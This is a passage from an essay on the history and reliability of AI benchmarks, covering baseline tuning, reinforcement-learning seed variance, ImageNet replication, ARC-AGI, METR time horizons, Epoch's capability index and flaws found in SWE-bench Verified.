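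A new system can also look good because its rival was not tuned enough. *Running Fast Standing Still*, a digest of studies on this problem, includes one in which researchers tuned the LSTM, a design from 1997, and found that it scored higher than newer designs on tests of predicting text. Another study looked at recent systems for searching documents, which their developers had compared with weak baselines, and found that they did not beat a 2009 method on a standard collection. Records like these were real scores, but they represented less progress than they seemed to, or none.

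In reinforcement learning, chance during training adds further uncertainty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged robot run, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's chance events. They split the runs into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average results. A researcher could have presented the groups as two different algorithms and concluded that one was better. This single example doesn't show how often five runs mislead, but Henderson and colleagues note that many papers used fewer than five or reported only their best runs.

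Settings also affected scores. Enlarging the network, with no other change, cut PPO's average reward on the same running task from 2,201 to −1,180. These experiments used simulated robots, but changes in the test rules caused similar confusion in Atari games.

### How well the rankings held up

All this suggests that records should be unreliable, and Hardt agrees that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked". According to statistical theory, researchers should lock test data away, but they put it on the internet and used it thousands of times. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes.

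Recht, one of the two critics who had spoken of alchemy, helped to check the damage. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. If years of competition had mainly fitted the models to the old test images, the newest models should have lost the most on the new ones. On CIFAR-10 they lost the least. An older network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while the best one fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. The scores lay close to a straight line:

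new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

An improvement from 90% to 95% on the old test therefore corresponded to a gain of about 8.5 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that overfitting to the old test was unlikely to have caused the drop. On ImageNet, they could recover the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest new images.

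The order of the models hardly changed overall, but it was less stable at the top. The best ImageNet model on the old test dropped to third on the new one, and the fourth-best rose to first. Only 0.4 points had separated them on the old test, and both scored 72.2% on the new one. Even on a benchmark that ranks methods well, a record won by a fraction of a point is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

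Hardt defends benchmarks on the basis of model rankings rather than accuracies. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, even though the images are very different in size and variety. Researchers could therefore test designs on CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, which took less computing, and run only the promising ones on ImageNet.

The defence is weaker for reinforcement learning, where a ranking can reverse between two similar tasks. Henderson and colleagues trained four algorithms on the running task and on another in which a one-legged robot hops:

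| Algorithm | Average reward, running | Average reward, hopping |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 | 1,632 |
| ACKTR | 3,888 | 2,546 |
| PPO | 3,043 | 2,715 |
| TRPO | 1,255 | 2,965 |

The ranking on one task is the reverse of the ranking on the other. Some of the gaps are within the margin of error, but DDPG clearly beat TRPO at running and clearly lost to it at hopping. Anyone who published only one of these columns could have decided which method won by choosing the column. This is a good reason to test on many games at once, as the ALE's designers had wanted.

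Methods developed for one benchmark often proved useful on other tasks, even though the trained systems did not. AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Its design was close to that of a network LeCun built in 1989, but it had 60 million weights instead of about 10,000 and was trained on graphics processors. DQN and Kim's sentiment classifier were also convolutional networks. Howard and Ruder tested their fine-tuning method partly on film reviews, and GPT-1 soon applied a similar procedure to a much wider range of tasks.

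It is harder to know which useful methods the benchmarks discouraged. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) argues that the choice of tasks can favour some types of model and hold back others that might have mattered later. Neural networks were out of fashion in the early 2000s because they were slow and difficult to train, and a benchmark result brought them back only once they could win. A contest gives no such help to an approach that still needs years of work to become competitive.

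## What this history says about reading today's benchmarks

People who know this history disagree about what it implies for current models. Some hold that winning on benchmarks has never amounted to general ability. Others think the comparison with DQN no longer holds, because one model now scores highly on many tests. A third group wants to measure generality more directly, using unfamiliar games, longer tasks, or whatever ability many benchmarks test in common.

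### Skill and the speed of learning it

In a 2021 paper, Raji and colleagues argue that a set of tests can't cover everything, because it is finite and its makers chose what went in. They compare it to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. Adding tasks, as GLUE did, makes a benchmark broader but can't make it a test of general ability.

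In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that a developer can raise a system's skill at a fixed task almost without limit by adding training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may mostly reflect what the developer supplied. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows. Agent57 does badly by that standard, since it needed 41 years of play per game to beat a tester who had practised for two hours.

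Chollet also designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For years the results supported Chollet's view. Scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet's remarks reposted in Willison (2024). Then OpenAI's o3, which had trained on the public practice puzzles, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Chollet wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

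The harder ARC-AGI-2 did not last much longer. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 contest entries solved 24% of its hidden puzzles. In his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet still described large-scale pretraining as having "plateaued on true generalization". By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%. The contest limited how much computing an entry could use, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but that limit can't plausibly explain such a large gap.

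Chollet may still be right about pretraining. Recent models also learn by reinforcement learning and reason at length before they answer, and the gains could come mostly from those. But anyone who took the low ARC scores as a sign that this line of research could not produce models that solve new puzzles was wrong. Raji and colleagues' argument holds up better because it concerns what a finite test can establish and does not depend on any model's score.

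### One model for many tests

Shunyu Yao, who helped create the coding benchmark SWE-bench, makes the best case that the old comparison fails. In *The Second Half* (2025), Yao argues that reinforcement learning has finally begun to generalise, and that a single recipe based on language and reasoning now handles software engineering, creative writing, olympiad mathematics, mouse and keyboard control, and long answers to questions. Most researchers would have laughed at this idea a year earlier, since many of them spend a whole PhD on one of these tasks.

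DQN used separate weights for each game, so its score in Breakout was no evidence of how well it played Pong. When one set of weights does well at both programming and mathematics, the two scores together are evidence of broad ability.

Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, warned of a related mistake in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). Researchers who wanted to counter hype often cited the failures of older systems as though the newest ones shared them. Bowman thought this would damage the field's credibility and leave people unprepared for the effects of more capable systems. Readers could make the same mistake with much of the evidence in earlier chapters of this history. For example, BERT's trouble with negation in 2019 is almost no evidence about a model from 2026.

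The weak point in Yao's position is the idea that nobody trained these models for the tasks they do well. Developers don't train a separate copy for each task, but they do train on kinds of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. High scores in coding and mathematics are therefore weaker evidence of how well a model would, say, choose a research direction than they would be if it had practised neither.

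Yao points out in the essay that AI has beaten world champions and passed bar exams without much visible effect on the economy. Yao blames this on tests that differ from real work in basic ways, and expects evaluation to matter more than training from now on.

### Games that nobody has practised

Like the ALE, two recent benchmarks test AI systems on games, but the games are new to the player. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) want to compare machines with people across all the games that people might invent for one another, giving both the same amount of play. Their first sample was 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC store Steam. A language model wrote simplified versions, and human players helped correct them. A new game takes about half an hour to make, so the collection can keep growing, and the researchers keep 90% of it private.

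Each of 106 people played ten of the games once, for two minutes per game. The seven models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second so they could plan. The best model averaged 8.5% of the median human score.

That average is a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them and so punishes failures heavily. Suppose a model reaches 30% of the human level in 65 games and 1%, the lowest score the method allows, in the other 35. Its ordinary mean is about 20%, but its geometric mean is

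30^0.65 × 1^0.35 ≈ 9.1%

The real results were much like this. The models made almost no progress in 30% to 40% of the games and usually reached 10% to 30% of the human level in the rest. They did worst in games that require memory, planning or working out unstated rules.

All seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025. Results on another set of unfamiliar games, ARC-AGI-3, suggest that these figures are badly out of date. Its games are turn-based and come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it in few moves. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests. The later scores below come from its leaderboard.

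| Model, with month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, September | 89.2% | 35.00% |
| GPT-6, September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small, November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
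| GPT-6.2, November | 95.8% | 100.00% |

A critic who quoted the spring scores in the autumn would have made exactly the mistake Bowman described.

ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games and took the median number of actions among those who finished a level as the human baseline. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, the largest GPT-6 model, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. The games are deterministic, as Atari games were for the Brute, but a program that tried everything and remembered what worked would use far too many actions to score well.

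This comes close to what Chollet asked for in 2019, and current models pass. The action count doesn't reflect what each player knew beforehand. A language model has been trained on far more text than any person has read, but people bring years of experience to a new game, and nobody has a good way to adjust the count for either.

The test rules matter as much as they did in Atari. ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, using tools that OpenAI built for this. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

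The standard harness treats every company's models alike, so it is better for ranking them. The second seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person doesn't forget their train of thought after every move. ARC Prize now reports both. It also declines to call Astra a general intelligence, because the games, unlike real situations, have fixed goals and a narrow format.

### How long a task takes a person

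METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Professionals attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long the successful attempts take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

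P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β sets how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. With h at two hours and β at 1, a model would complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, though the name misleads many readers into thinking that the model works for two hours. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

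The time horizons of leading models had been doubling about every four months. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) has since reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

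In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much METR's results depend on the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting the people who failed at a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more able people, a possible bias that remains untested.

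The harshest criticism is Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, which argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Witkin objects that the human sample is small and unrepresentative, and that the tasks are artificial because a program can score all of them, few penalize mistakes, and none involves working with anyone else. Witkin's conclusion goes too far, since a trend that survives reanalysis measures something. But METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

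There is now some evidence on how much worse agents do on real work than on benchmark tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete the company's real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By May, METR was warning that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. A model with a 16-hour horizon should complete well over half of METR's three-hour tasks (84% if β is 1).

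Naam concludes from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the charts badly overstate what AI does in real work, and that the gap is growing. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because OpenAI's and METR's figures differ in their tasks, models and estimates of human time. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks also still doubled in seven months.

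*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update to its tests, adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that gains on checkable tasks continued at an exponential rate. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Brundage extrapolated median Atari scores with some success but had no way to predict when transfer learning would improve. The time-horizon trend likewise gives no way to predict when models will improve at tasks that call for judgement.

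### One number from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI looks for what benchmarks have in common. Its Capabilities Index treats a model's score on each benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together from many published scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. When a benchmark saturates, harder ones can take over without breaking the series, which was impossible with SST-2.

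METR used Anthropic's version of the index in a study of the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

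The formula assumes that capability is a single quantity, so a more capable model should do better on every benchmark. The ARC scores fit that assumption poorly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored five points higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2 but 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3. The leaderboard does not list the harness used for each score, and different harnesses could explain part of the reversal.

An index also misses whatever its benchmarks leave out. Most of the solved problems in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's count were Atari games, and an index built largely from coding, mathematics and question answering will barely measure whether a model can design a useful experiment. The 1.9-fold acceleration is good evidence of faster progress on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks test.

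### The life of SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks show how quickly a good test can stop being useful. SWE-bench, from 2023, collects real problems that people reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. The fix is accepted if the code then passes the project's own tests, including some that the original code fails. Many of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and kept 500. Scores on this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models.

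By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. In one case the tests required a function called get_annotation, but the problem description did not mention that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

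A model that solved every problem except the 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The record was therefore within three points of the highest score a model could reach without luck or inside knowledge.

Some models could draw on information that was not in the problem descriptions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting missing from the description, but the model's written reasoning mentioned that the project had added this setting in a later version. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes from memory, sometimes word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now carries the label "Flawed".

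Freiesleben and Zezulka give a formula for what went wrong:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Any inference from benchmark scores depends on assumptions. Inferring that a model can repair software it has never seen assumes, among other things, that the tests accept every correct repair, that the model has not seen the answers, and that 12 Python projects resemble other software. The audit refuted the first two assumptions, so the scores, though real, no longer supported the inference that most readers drew from them.

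The replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, had similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation of it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. It could have done so because the tests were too lenient to catch an incomplete fix, or because it guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state.

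FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, instead tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's checklist covering correct behaviour, harm to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

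A code change can pass its tests and still be one no maintainer would want, so a high score on SWE-bench Verified doesn't imply a high score on FrontierCode. FrontierCode's grades are predictions of what maintainers would accept, since nobody submits the changes to the projects. Cognition also sells coding agents, and the ALE's designers had wanted tests from an independent party. Leaving the tasks to outside developers only partly addresses that concern.

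### Where the old lesson applies

Training a model on tasks that resemble a test can raise its score even if it has never seen the answers. OpenAI's sentiment network did well on film reviews partly because it was trained on 82 million product reviews. Models can't memorise solutions to ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, but the public games reveal the format, and a company could build thousands of similar games to train on.

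A benchmark score can be checked against a second test of the same ability in a different format. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on grid puzzles and 2.55% on interactive games, so its grid puzzle score was poor evidence that it could work out unfamiliar rules in general. Fable 5.2 scored above 93% on both, which is harder to explain by preparation for one format. The check would be stronger if the two tests came from different organisations.

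Unchanged test conditions can also hide a weakness, as they did for the Pong agents that lost once HackAtari made the opponent stand still. Coding agents face changed conditions in real work, where their success can vary by task in ways that a single benchmark score for "coding" would hide. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, 35% of those involving launching one, and 25% of those involving writing code to run finished models.

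None of these worries applies to a new mathematical proof. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. There was no answer to leak and no test set to tune against. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so careless grading could not have let a wrong proof through. The result also matters in itself, whereas an Atari record mattered only for what it suggested about a method.

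It is direct evidence of mathematical ability at the highest level, but mathematics is also where automatic checking works best.
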